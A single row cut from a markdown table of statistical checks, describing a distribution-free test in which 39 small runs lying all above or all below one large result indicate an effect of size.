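| The same, without assuming a bell curve | 39 small runs, all above or all below the large result | Same distribution at both scales if size has no effect |
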